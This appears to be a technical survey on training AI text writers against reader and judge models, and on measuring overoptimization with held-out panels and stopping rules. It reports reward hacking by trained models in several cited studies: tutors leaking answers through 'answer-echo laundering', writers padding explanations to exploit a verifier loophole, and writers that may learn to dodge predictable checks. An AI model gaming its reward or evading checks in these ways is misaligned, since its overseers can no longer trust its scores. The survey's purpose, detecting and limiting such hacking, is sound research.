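Hiding the tutor's words left another loophole. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's notes. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering", and their judge now rejects lessons in which the tutor dictates the student's words. They also suggest training with several different students to avoid overfitting to one student's mistakes. That alone would not stop a tutor from giving away the answer, because any capable student can copy it.

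### Common misconceptions

Readers can also share a false belief. Suppose a text says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model that wrote the answer key made the same mistake. Every reader that accepts the claim then raises the text's reward. If the key is correct, readers with the false belief may instead reject a true text and lower its reward.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make the same mistake. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

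A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it was a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key.

Some of the shared errors came from problems with the test questions. A few of the hardest questions referred to a document the models weren't given or to a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one answer option contradicted itself by giving a figure as "thirty percent (10%)". The test also had no writer optimizing text against the models. Such a writer could make shared errors more common by learning to exploit them, as the model in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment did.

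Models also make similar errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average pairwise correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the probability of "yes". Part of this correlation would occur even with independent forecasters, because an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

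### Shared responses to surface features

Readers may also respond to the same feature of a text's form. If a question offers "dog" and "bicycle" as options, a reader will probably favor the one the caption mentions. A caption that lists many likely objects could then score well without describing the picture correctly. The reward models from five pretraining runs had this kind of fault, as they all favored answers written as lists.

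Two of the five questions that all the models missed in the Colombian law test may be another example, because their correct options were "both" and "none". Manrique and colleagues found that models tend to choose a specific, plausible option instead of these. A text could convey the right facts and still get a low score because every reader avoids the correct option.

In the same study, the models also wrote 11,055 free-text answers to legal questions, which automated judges scored separately for relevance and correctness. The models' average relevance scores were high, between 0.73 and 0.82, but the correlation between an answer's relevance and its correctness was only 0.08. A reader that trusts answers because they sound relevant will therefore often trust wrong ones.

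Training against several readers may make these faults harder to find. It removes tricks that work on only one reader, so the remaining tricks are more likely to work on held-out readers too. For example, images optimized to fool several classifiers fool unseen classifiers more often than images optimized to fool only one.

### Text that models can read and people can't

Models can use some kinds of text that most people struggle to read. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reported that GPT-4 could answer questions about a passage even when the letters in its words were scrambled. Reader models with this ability will overrate such text when it is meant for people.

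Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress passages without keeping them readable for people. The models mixed languages, abbreviations, emojis and mathematical symbols. A made-up line in this style is "Ana✈Lima +3h ∵fog", meaning that fog delayed Ana's flight to Lima by three hours. A person can work out one such line, but a whole page is much harder.

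University students answered fewer questions correctly with the compressed passages than with the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. This part of the study used only ten passages, with three questions about each.

The compressed text also worked for readers from different developers. In a test with 214 questions, six models from six developers answered 89% to 94% correctly after reading passages compressed by GPT-5.4, compared with 93% to 97% after reading the originals. An ensemble of these six readers would therefore have rated the compressed passages almost as highly as the originals. The readers scored only 69% to 77% on passages compressed by Kimi, so the result also depends on which model writes the compressed text.

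Zhu and colleagues got this text by asking for it, so their experiment doesn't show that a reader reward would lead a writer to produce it. Rewarding short text would make such writing more likely. A KL penalty would probably make it less likely, because language models assign it very low probability. Qwen3-8B's perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, was about 15 for the original passages and 301 for the compressed ones.

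### Estimating shared error without an answer key

Given Afrin and Shihab's proof, the only way forward is to add information that the scores don't contain. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* does this with pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, and using the method doesn't require knowing which.

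Two models judge each claim in a set of these pairs separately, and a model accepts a claim if it gives "Yes" a probability above 50%. If both models accept both claims in a pair, they have made the same error, because one of the claims must be false. The share of pairs where this happens is the "consistency floor", a lower limit on how often both models accept a false claim.

Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false claim. Without an answer key, those errors can look the same as correct judgments.

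How often two models make the same error depends on both their error rates and the correlation between their errors. If each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8% of false claims. Halving the correlation lowers this to 6.4%, while halving both error rates instead lowers it to 3.7%. Using more accurate readers can therefore reduce shared errors more than using readers whose errors are less alike.

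The study tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. It judged whether a model accepted a claim either by the model's answer or by a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers, and 9.1% when judged by one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

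Choosing models from different families had little effect on the rate of shared error. The rate went from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other, while the rate for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

On the four datasets with suitable pairs, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' answers. These figures are inflated because the models answered "Yes" too often and so accepted many contradictory pairs. Correcting for this lowered the range to 30% to 78%. A model trained to answer consistently would rarely contradict itself, so a low floor doesn't mean that its errors are rare.

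The floor also doesn't show which of the other accepted claims are false. To find them, the study ranked the claims that both probes accepted, starting with those on which the less certain probe was closest to its decision boundary. With the better type of probe, a shared error ranked above a true claim 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. The ranking needs no labels for the claims under review, although training the probes requires labeled data. Classifiers trained to recognize shared errors did worse than the ranking on unfamiliar datasets, at 64% to 66%.

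For a reader ensemble, the paired claims could be statements about what a text says, such as "The bus leaves before noon" and "The bus leaves at noon or later". This would be a new use of the method, which the study tested on fixed claims and with only two models at a time. The guarantee would also fail if a pair were badly written and both claims were true. Even a perfect set of pairs would measure only contradictions, so other checks are necessary.

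### Checks that don't rely on agreement

Changing a statement in the text shows whether readers' answers depend on it. If a text says that a bus leaves at three o'clock, a tester can change the time to five and ask the readers again. A reader that still answers "three" got the time from somewhere else, such as another sentence or the wording of the question. If a reader answers "five", it used the altered statement, but the test doesn't show whether the original was true.

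To test for leakage, the tester changes only the final answer in the explanation. If an explanation of how to sum the prime factors of 85,085 now ends with 54 instead of 53, a reader that answers "54" probably copied it. A reader that answers "53" may have followed the steps or may already have known how to solve the problem, so the tester also needs the reader's score without the explanation. There is little direct evidence so far on how well altering facts exposes the faults of trained writers.

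Testing on new questions checks whether an explanation conveys a method. Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each problem with different numbers or a different story. The same model then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team kept the problem only if the answers matched. They also rejected problems that were too easy for the student or much easier or harder than the original. For captions, the equivalent is a new set of questions about the same picture. Success on new questions doesn't rule out leakage, because Macina and colleagues found that tutors that often gave away solutions produced almost the same gain as the other tutors.

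A text that passes these tests can still be false. *RORA* (2024), a later method that corrects explanation scores for leakage, doesn't check whether an explanation is factual. Checking this requires comparing each claim in the text with the picture, document or solution it describes.

Manrique and colleagues used a judge model to check 5,140 legal citations in the models' answers. It classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as citing a real source that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% as citing a law or ruling that doesn't exist. Checking only whether each source exists would therefore have missed nearly all the errors. A legal team checked the citations in a sample of answers and agreed with the judge's warnings about wrong or invented citations in 91% of cases.

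People can catch faults that models miss, but whether they do depends on the task they are given. Hase and colleagues found that crowd workers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked the answer, and that leakage predicted their ratings better than any other measure tested. Giving people the same task as the reader models avoids relying on people's opinions of the text. In another test, the researchers themselves looked for leaks and found them in 87 of 214 cases that the model had classified as non-leaking.

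People may also share the models' misconceptions, since models learn from human writing. Spiro compared forecasting errors in five subject areas and found that, before ChatGPT's release, people and models had similar biases (correlation 0.87). Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, and the result was just short of statistical significance. Still, because people may share these misconceptions, it is safer to give human checkers the source as well as the text when they check factual claims.

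Mistakes in an outside check can also look like shared reader error. If a check rates a text too low, all the readers appear to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that using two checks solves this problem if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the readers' errors. The analyst subtracts each check's scores from the readers' scores and calculates the covariance between the two sets of differences, so the checks' errors cancel on average.

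They recommend different kinds of checks, such as an exact test of the answer and a separate judge. Two judge models from different families were a poor substitute, and their scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the method's guaranteed limit on the error was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

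## Held-out readers and the gap that signals overoptimization

Testing with a reader from outside the training ensemble can expose a private code that only the writer and its training readers understand, though no panel of models can expose an error that all its members share. In the picture game, the writer's messages worked 98% of the time with the training reader but only 37% with held-out readers. With pretrained language models, the gap is likely to be smaller and to grow slowly, so a team has to measure it during training and decide when it is large enough to matter.

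### Comparing gains instead of scores

Let T(t) be the training readers' average success rate with the texts that the writer produces at training step t, and let H(t) be the held-out readers' average. The held-out gap is the difference between their gains since the start of training:

gap(t) = [T(t) − T(0)] − [H(t) − H(0)]

Weaker held-out readers can score below the training readers without any overfitting. If the training readers rise from 60% to 80% and the held-out readers from 40% to 60%, the training readers are 20 points ahead at both the start and the end, but the held-out gap, which is the difference between the two groups' gains, is zero. With stronger held-out readers, equal final scores can hide overfitting. If the held-out readers rise only from 75% to 80%, both groups end at 80%, but the training readers gained 20 points and the held-out readers 5, so the gap is 15 points.

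Computing the gap from lift gives the same result, because a frozen reader's unaided score cancels in the subtraction.

*SeekJudge* (2026) applies the same formula to agents that operate a computer, comparing pass rates under the reward model and a rule-based check. The reward model OS-Themis was stricter than the check throughout training, so the raw difference in pass rates never suggested inflated scores. But its pass rate went from 16.9 points below the check's to 13.9 points below, so it gained about 3 points more than the check's did. With another reward model, CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the rule-based rate by 5.1, a gap of 25 points.

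Subtracting the starting scores also removes any fixed bias. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that reward models overrated text from a writer in their own model family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than other reward models did. This bias existed before any optimization and barely grew as best-of-n selection became stricter, so it would distort a comparison of raw scores but have little effect on the difference between gains.

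The formula can't correct for readers that benefit less from any text. If weak held-out readers can use only half of what a better caption offers, they might rise from 40% to 50% while the training readers rise from 60% to 80%. The gap between their gains is 10 points, although the writer hasn't learned any private code. Testing both groups on good reference texts helps identify this case. If the reference texts bring the training readers to 90% and the held-out readers to 55%, each group has made two thirds of the gain that the reference texts produce.

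Wang, Du and colleagues also express the difference as a share, which they call the capture index. In the notation used here, it is

1 − [H(t) − H(0)]/[T(t) − T(0)]

With gains of 20 points on the training readers and 5 points on the held-out readers, 75% of the improvement did not transfer. This share is unstable when the training gain is small, so it is calculated only once that gain reaches a quarter of a standard deviation.

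### What the curves can look like

When both curves rise together, the writer is learning something that unfamiliar readers can use. Sometimes the held-out curve rises faster. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a prompt optimized with judges from one model family. On 12 held-out tasks, scores rose by 0.129 with a judge from another family and by 0.069 with the original judges.

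If the held-out curve flattens while the training curve keeps rising, further training no longer improves the text for other readers. Wang, Du and colleagues saw this when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and tracked its quality with two larger ones. The larger models' average score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed level, while the training reward kept rising. The share of the training-reward gain that did not appear in the larger models' scores grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end.

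A falling held-out curve is more serious, because the text is getting worse for readers outside the ensemble. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The researchers don't interpret the size of this gap, because Claude may just be stricter. Constant strictness can't make Claude's score fall while GPT-4o-mini's rises, though an error that changes with the trained model's style could.

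Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using a one-billion-parameter judge that was not given the correct answers. The share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%.

Both curves can also rise while the text gets worse, when the readers share a blind spot or the tasks don't test what matters. The held-out gap then stays near zero.

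### Training readers, a validation panel and a final panel

Held-out readers have two jobs, and each needs its own panel. A validation panel attempts the tasks at regular intervals, and the team uses its results to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. A final panel attempts them once, after the team has made every decision, and its result is the one to report.

Regular checks can add little to the cost of reader calls. If three validation readers each answer four questions about each of 500 texts, they make 6,000 calls. Running this check every 25 steps adds an average of 240 calls per step, about 3% of the 8,192 in the earlier captioning example. If each validation call cost 20 times as much as a training call, which is the price difference between the two judges in *Rubric Dropout*, the checks would add nearly 60% to the cost of reader calls.

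The split should keep readers from the same model family in the same group. A held-out reader that is a fine-tuned copy of a training reader would probably understand much of the same private code, so the gap would look too small. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect among reward models from one pretraining run. With readers from six families, a team could put two families in each group. Family is only a rough guide to shared errors, so readers from different families that make unusually similar errors in a pilot test should also go in the same group.

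The tasks must also be new. Otherwise the writer may have learned what to say about particular training pictures, and its text could help every reader on those pictures without being better in general. New tasks alone are not enough. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that rewards on held-out examples rose along with training rewards, which suggests that the model improved on more than its training prompts. But the same judge scored both sets, with no other judge for comparison, so a writer that exploited this judge could have produced the same curves.

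The training readers and held-out readers should attempt the same new tasks with the same texts, because comparing the reward logged during training with a separate held-out test mixes several effects. In Wang's experiments, training accuracy rose by up to 24 points under one judge, while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. However, the model sampled its training answers randomly but always chose the most likely next token for the held-out answers. In tests on some of the trained models, most of the early rise came from the random samples moving closer to the answers that were already most likely under the model.

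Repeatedly selecting checkpoints on the validation panel gradually makes the panel part of training. Even if 20 checkpoints are equally good, their measured scores will differ by chance. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will overstate the true value by about 3.7 points on average. In Wang's study, the best average gain in held-out accuracy under any judge was 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.4. That gain was also the largest of 20 to 25 evaluations, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

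Taking the highest score also exaggerates any later decline. In simulations by Wang, Du and colleagues where quality never fell, subtracting the final score from the highest one gave an average apparent loss of 0.09 standard deviations. Averaging neighboring evaluations before subtracting reduced this to 0.02.

Choosing one of 20 checkpoints gives the writer at most 4.3 bits about the validation panel, far less than thousands of rewards per training step provide. But teams also use validation results to choose the KL penalty, the aggregation rule and the readers themselves, and over dozens of runs these choices favor writers that happen to suit the validation panel. If a poor result on the final panel leads the team to change the training, that panel has become a validation panel too, and the next version needs new readers for its final test.

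### Graders that agree less and less

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of training and held-out evaluators. Its evaluators are judges in the sense used earlier, because they grade answers against a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) and do not perform a task. The results therefore show how optimized text can exploit a grader, but not how often it would fail with a reader.

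The team trained the writer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions in medicine and science. During training, a verifier model judged which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in the reward. The team ran the training with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

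Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated how many of these credits the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate(t) = (sum of w × N × J)/(sum of w × N)

The sums cover all criteria for all test questions, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Otherwise each is 0. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 200 and the panel unanimously rejects some with a combined weight of 78, the rate is 39%.

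The table gives results for 300 test questions per subject. Agreement is the share of criteria on which the verifier matched the panel's majority when grading answers from the untrained writer.

| Verifier | Subject | Agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
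| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the new credit was for criteria that no panel model marked as met. In medicine, this share rose similarly for writer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting at about 39% and increasing by about 25 points.

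The rise is more informative than the starting level, because a verifier that changes its verdicts at random produces false new credits even if the writer learns nothing. But the rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer. Requiring all three panel models to reject a criterion makes the count conservative, which matters because GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both verifiers and might share some of their errors.

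Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, support the panel's findings. On 1,000 examples, the score of the writer trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The weak-verifier decline is small and comes from a single training run, but all five scores after step 200 were below the peak.

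The panel is not a perfect reference either. On a 100-point measure of agreement with human experts, its members scored 79 to 81, the strong verifier scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits the panel disputed may have been correct.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 false credits by type. In 36% of them, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example by naming a drug without the required dose. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both verifiers, in both subjects and throughout training. Adding more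 verifiers might therefore reduce the number of errors without adding a verifier that avoids any one of these types entirely. The categories are broad, though, and two verifiers can make the same type of error on different answers.

### A better score and a worse answer

The same three panel models then compared answers written before and after training, without seeing the rubric. For the medical writer trained with the strong verifier, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

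The judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out.

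The instructions may have contributed to this reversal. They told judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. On HealthBench questions, where the rubrics gave penalties more weight, about 57% of clear majority verdicts favored the untrained model when judges had no rubric.

A held-out panel that uses the same rubric can't detect this problem, because the fault lies in the rubric. Held-out readers also can't detect invented details if their questions don't penalize them, as in *CCCaption*. New readers therefore have to be combined with new kinds of tasks.

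### A stopping signal without a panel

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal in the writer's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the writer's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measured how probable the same writer would find those answers without the rubric:

D(t) = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

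D, called the self-internalization gap, is an answer's average log-probability per token without the rubric minus its average with the rubric. It is normally negative because answers written with the rubric in view are less probable without it. For example, if the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, D is −0.4. A value closer to zero means that the writer, without seeing the rubric, has learned to answer more as it would if it had seen it.

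With the weak verifier, D stopped improving in the middle of training, while the reward kept rising. Across the four main runs, D's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and D peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, for writers of three sizes, stopping at D's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13 points below the best on a 100-point scale. Stopping at the highest training reward gave a score 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best.

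The method works only if the writer produces good answers when it sees the criteria, as it did here. In medicine, the panel scored answers written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, compared with 0.25 to 0.38 for answers written without it. But D has the same faults as the rubric. With the strong verifier, D kept improving until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

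A similar signal for reader rewards could come from comparing captions written with and without seeing the reader's questions. Nobody has tested this, and it would be risky for explanations, because a writer that sees the questions could give away the answers. The signal also involves no reader, so it can't show whether a text works for an unfamiliar reader.

### How large a gap has to be

If a reader succeeds on 70% of 500 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

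√(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205

or about 2 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 2.9 points if they come from separate sets of tasks. A three-point difference is then only about one standard error and could easily be noise. The held-out gap contains four scores, two from the start of training and two from the current step. If all four were independent, its standard error would be 4.1 points.

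Using the same tasks and texts for both groups reduces this error. A difficult task or a poor text lowers both groups' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that variation. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ across tasks, pairing multiplies the standard error of their difference by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 2.9 points to about 2.0.

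For the held-out gap, the calculation starts with each task i:

gᵢ = (training readers' gain on task i) − (held-out readers' gain on task i)

The gap is the average of the gᵢ, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. If the standard deviation is 0.45, 500 tasks give a standard error of 2 points. The test would need 900 tasks for a three-point gap to equal two standard errors.

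*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences with their standard errors. In a clear case from *Better Call Reward* (2026), the training reward climbed, but on 320 held-out legal examples training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with a paired standard error of about 3.

Several questions about one text are not independent tasks, because a bad caption can make a reader fail all of them. If 125 captions have four questions each and the correlation between results for the same caption is 0.3, the 500 results carry about as much information as 263 independent ones, which raises the standard error of a 70% success rate from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points. Resampling whole texts instead of individual questions accounts for this correlation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting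 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, and cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

More tasks can't make up for having few readers, because they show more precisely how those readers respond but reveal little about how another would. If three held-out readers gain 12, 3 and 0 points, the average gain is 5, but the standard error from the differences between them is 3.6 points, and with only three readers that figure is itself very uncertain. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a mixed-effects model for comparing several models on the same questions, which separates variation between groups of related questions from the remaining noise. Adding a term for variation between readers would extend it to this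 problem. The report should also give each reader's gain, because an average can hide a reader with no gain.

Held-out accuracy also varies between training runs. In Wang's study, one run gained 8.5 points at its best checkpoint, but the average gain across the four runs with the same writer and judge never exceeded 3.0 points.

### Rules for stopping

A simple rule is to stop after several declines in a row and keep the best earlier checkpoint. *EvalStop* (2026) tests this on simulated training curves, where it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs early. False stops can be more common on real curves if they flatten. When quality is constant and the errors are independent, three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. Twenty evaluations contain 18 sequences of three, so a rule that stops after two declines would give three false alarms on average. Requiring three declines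 reduces the average to about 0.7.

It also helps to require a minimum decline before stopping. One reasonable rule is to stop when the validation panel's score is more than two paired standard errors below its smoothed peak at two evaluations in a row. To avoid wasted training, a team can also stop when the held-out score has not risen for a set number of steps. The team should choose these thresholds before training, because choosing them after seeing the curves is another way of fitting the validation panel.

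### Tests against a larger judge

Two studies from late 2026 compare the training signal with a reference throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. The model wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters picked the better one, and training made that story more likely. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on readers' votes on Reddit, rated the results but was not used to train the models.

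Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the large judge more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained writers that reached a higher peak rating. Similarly, a version of one reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. Tests on ordinary texts before training are therefore useful for rejecting poor evaluators, but they don't replace held-out scores during training.

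Writers trained with judges that answered immediately lost an average of 60 rating points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point lead means winning about 68% of comparisons. With reasoning judges, the largest writer peaked around step 130 and a medium-sized one around step 320, so larger writers may need more frequent checks.

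All the judges and writers came from the Qwen3 family, which limits what the ratings show about quality. When Raychev and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 model to compare the best stories from the two methods, it preferred the stories from training with immediate answers in 42 of 80 cases, about half. In one highly rated set, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Because the larger model came from the same family as the training judge, it may also have failed to penalize such repetition.

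### Tests against an exact reference

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by using a task with an exact answer. The writer had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could calculate exactly which features were responsible for each decision. The true score rewarded explanations for citing those features and no others.

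The team trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several imperfect verifiers. The exact program also scored every explanation, but its scores did not affect the reward. The true score on 96 held-out cases was 0.731 before training. The table shows the true score after training, with two numbers where the team ran the training twice.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
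|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature's citation 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Has an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model that identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The verifier in the second row has a loophole, because citing every feature always determines the decision. The writer learned to pad its explanations, and in one run the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the held-out cases while the true score fell to 0.667, a drop of about 2.4 standard errors even without pairing.

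Checking only the decision led to a different failure. Nearly every explanation soon stated the right decision, so all the texts in a group received the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the writer no training signal. A training curve that reaches its maximum early can therefore mean the tasks have become too easy.

The outdated policy shows again why raw differences mislead. Its scores ended 0.31 to 0.38 below the true ones, but it still ranked most explanations correctly, and training with it worked about as well as training with the exact program. Before training, the team measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50%, no better than chance, for the check of the decision alone, and 21% for the check with the padding loophole. This rate, whether the verifier scored too high or too low, and how often all the rewards in a group were equal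 together predicted which kind of failure would follow.

In ten further runs with other software, models and settings, the verifier with the padding loophole always gave worse results than the exact program, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the team could not explain the difference.

### What to do when the gap widens

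Before changing anything, it helps to look at the tasks that the training readers have recently begun to solve but every held-out reader still fails. This applies the idea of the exploitation rate to readers. The texts for these tasks may contain strange wording, or they may be good but the held-out readers are too weak to use them.

Stopping training requires nothing extra and is often the best response. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to slow the decline by leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step. In science, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4, but the unmodified run had already peaked at 67.5. Stopping near that peak would have preserved more quality than leaving out criteria did. But stopping also gives up anything the writer could still have learned from a better reward.

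Returning to an earlier checkpoint requires saved copies of the writer. If training resumes with the same readers and settings, the writer will probably learn to exploit the same weakness again. The chosen checkpoint's high score may also be partly luck, which testing it on the final panel can reveal.

Adding a validation reader to the training ensemble gives the writer another reader to satisfy, but that reader is no longer held out, so the team needs a replacement. Each additional reader also adds computation to every training step. Replacing a weak reader with a stronger one can be more effective, as the two verifiers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study suggest, but a stronger reader usually requires more computation per call.

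A smaller gap doesn't guarantee better text. Wang, Du and colleagues trained a writer on the minimum score from two reward models of different families. The share of the gain that their reference did not confirm fell from 41% to 22%. But judges from another family preferred the trained writer's answers to the starting model's only 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% with a single reward model. The answers also grew from 424 to 728 tokens. They trained with the pair in only two runs, and the results varied.

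The reference can also score a random part of the training texts. Wang, Du and colleagues did this for 20% of the answers, with a penalty when the training reward was much too high. The judges then preferred the trained writer 71.4% of the time. This method requires more calls to an expensive model, which can no longer serve as an independent check. When the team instead checked answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. The difference from random checks was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a writer may learn to avoid a predictable check.

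A stronger KL penalty leaves the writer less room to develop a private code. In the same study, the reference score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with a very weak penalty, and at most 0.007 with penalties 10 and 50 times as strong. But the penalty also limits useful changes. Raychev and colleagues' strongest setting reached a peak rating of only about 378, compared with 1,122 for the weakest. Those runs lasted about 260 steps, so part of the gap may come from slower progress rather than a lower limit on quality.

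## Whether the text helps unfamiliar models and people

Most of the held-out evaluators in the previous section graded text instead of using it. A more direct test is to give the writer's text to a reader that played no part in training and check whether that reader does its task better. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this test, though they often lack a necessary control.

Other studies take text that a model wrote for its own use, such as its reasoning about a problem, and give it to different models. They show how much one model's text helps another when nobody has trained for that. They can't show whether training against a reader causes overfitting, because the reward didn't depend on a reader.

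### A writer that takes turns with its reader

In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the writer, to help a frozen copy of the same model, the reader, to reason. The two take turns adding passages to one chain of reasoning. The reader goes first and gives the final answer at the end. The basic reward is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A passage is therefore valuable if the reader tends to reach the right answer after it, even if the passage itself solves nothing.

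After training, a stronger model replaces the reader. The two models exchange ordinary text, so they can come from different developers and use different tokens.

In the smaller experiments, the writer and the training reader were both Qwen3-1.7B, and the held-out reader was the larger Qwen3-4B. The table shows the share of correct answers on 128 mathematics problems and 128 logic questions. The "solo solver" is a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to solve the problems alone.

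| Reader | Writer | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 81.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Solo solver | 88.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained with a reader | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Solo solver | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained with a reader | 96.1% | 82.8% |

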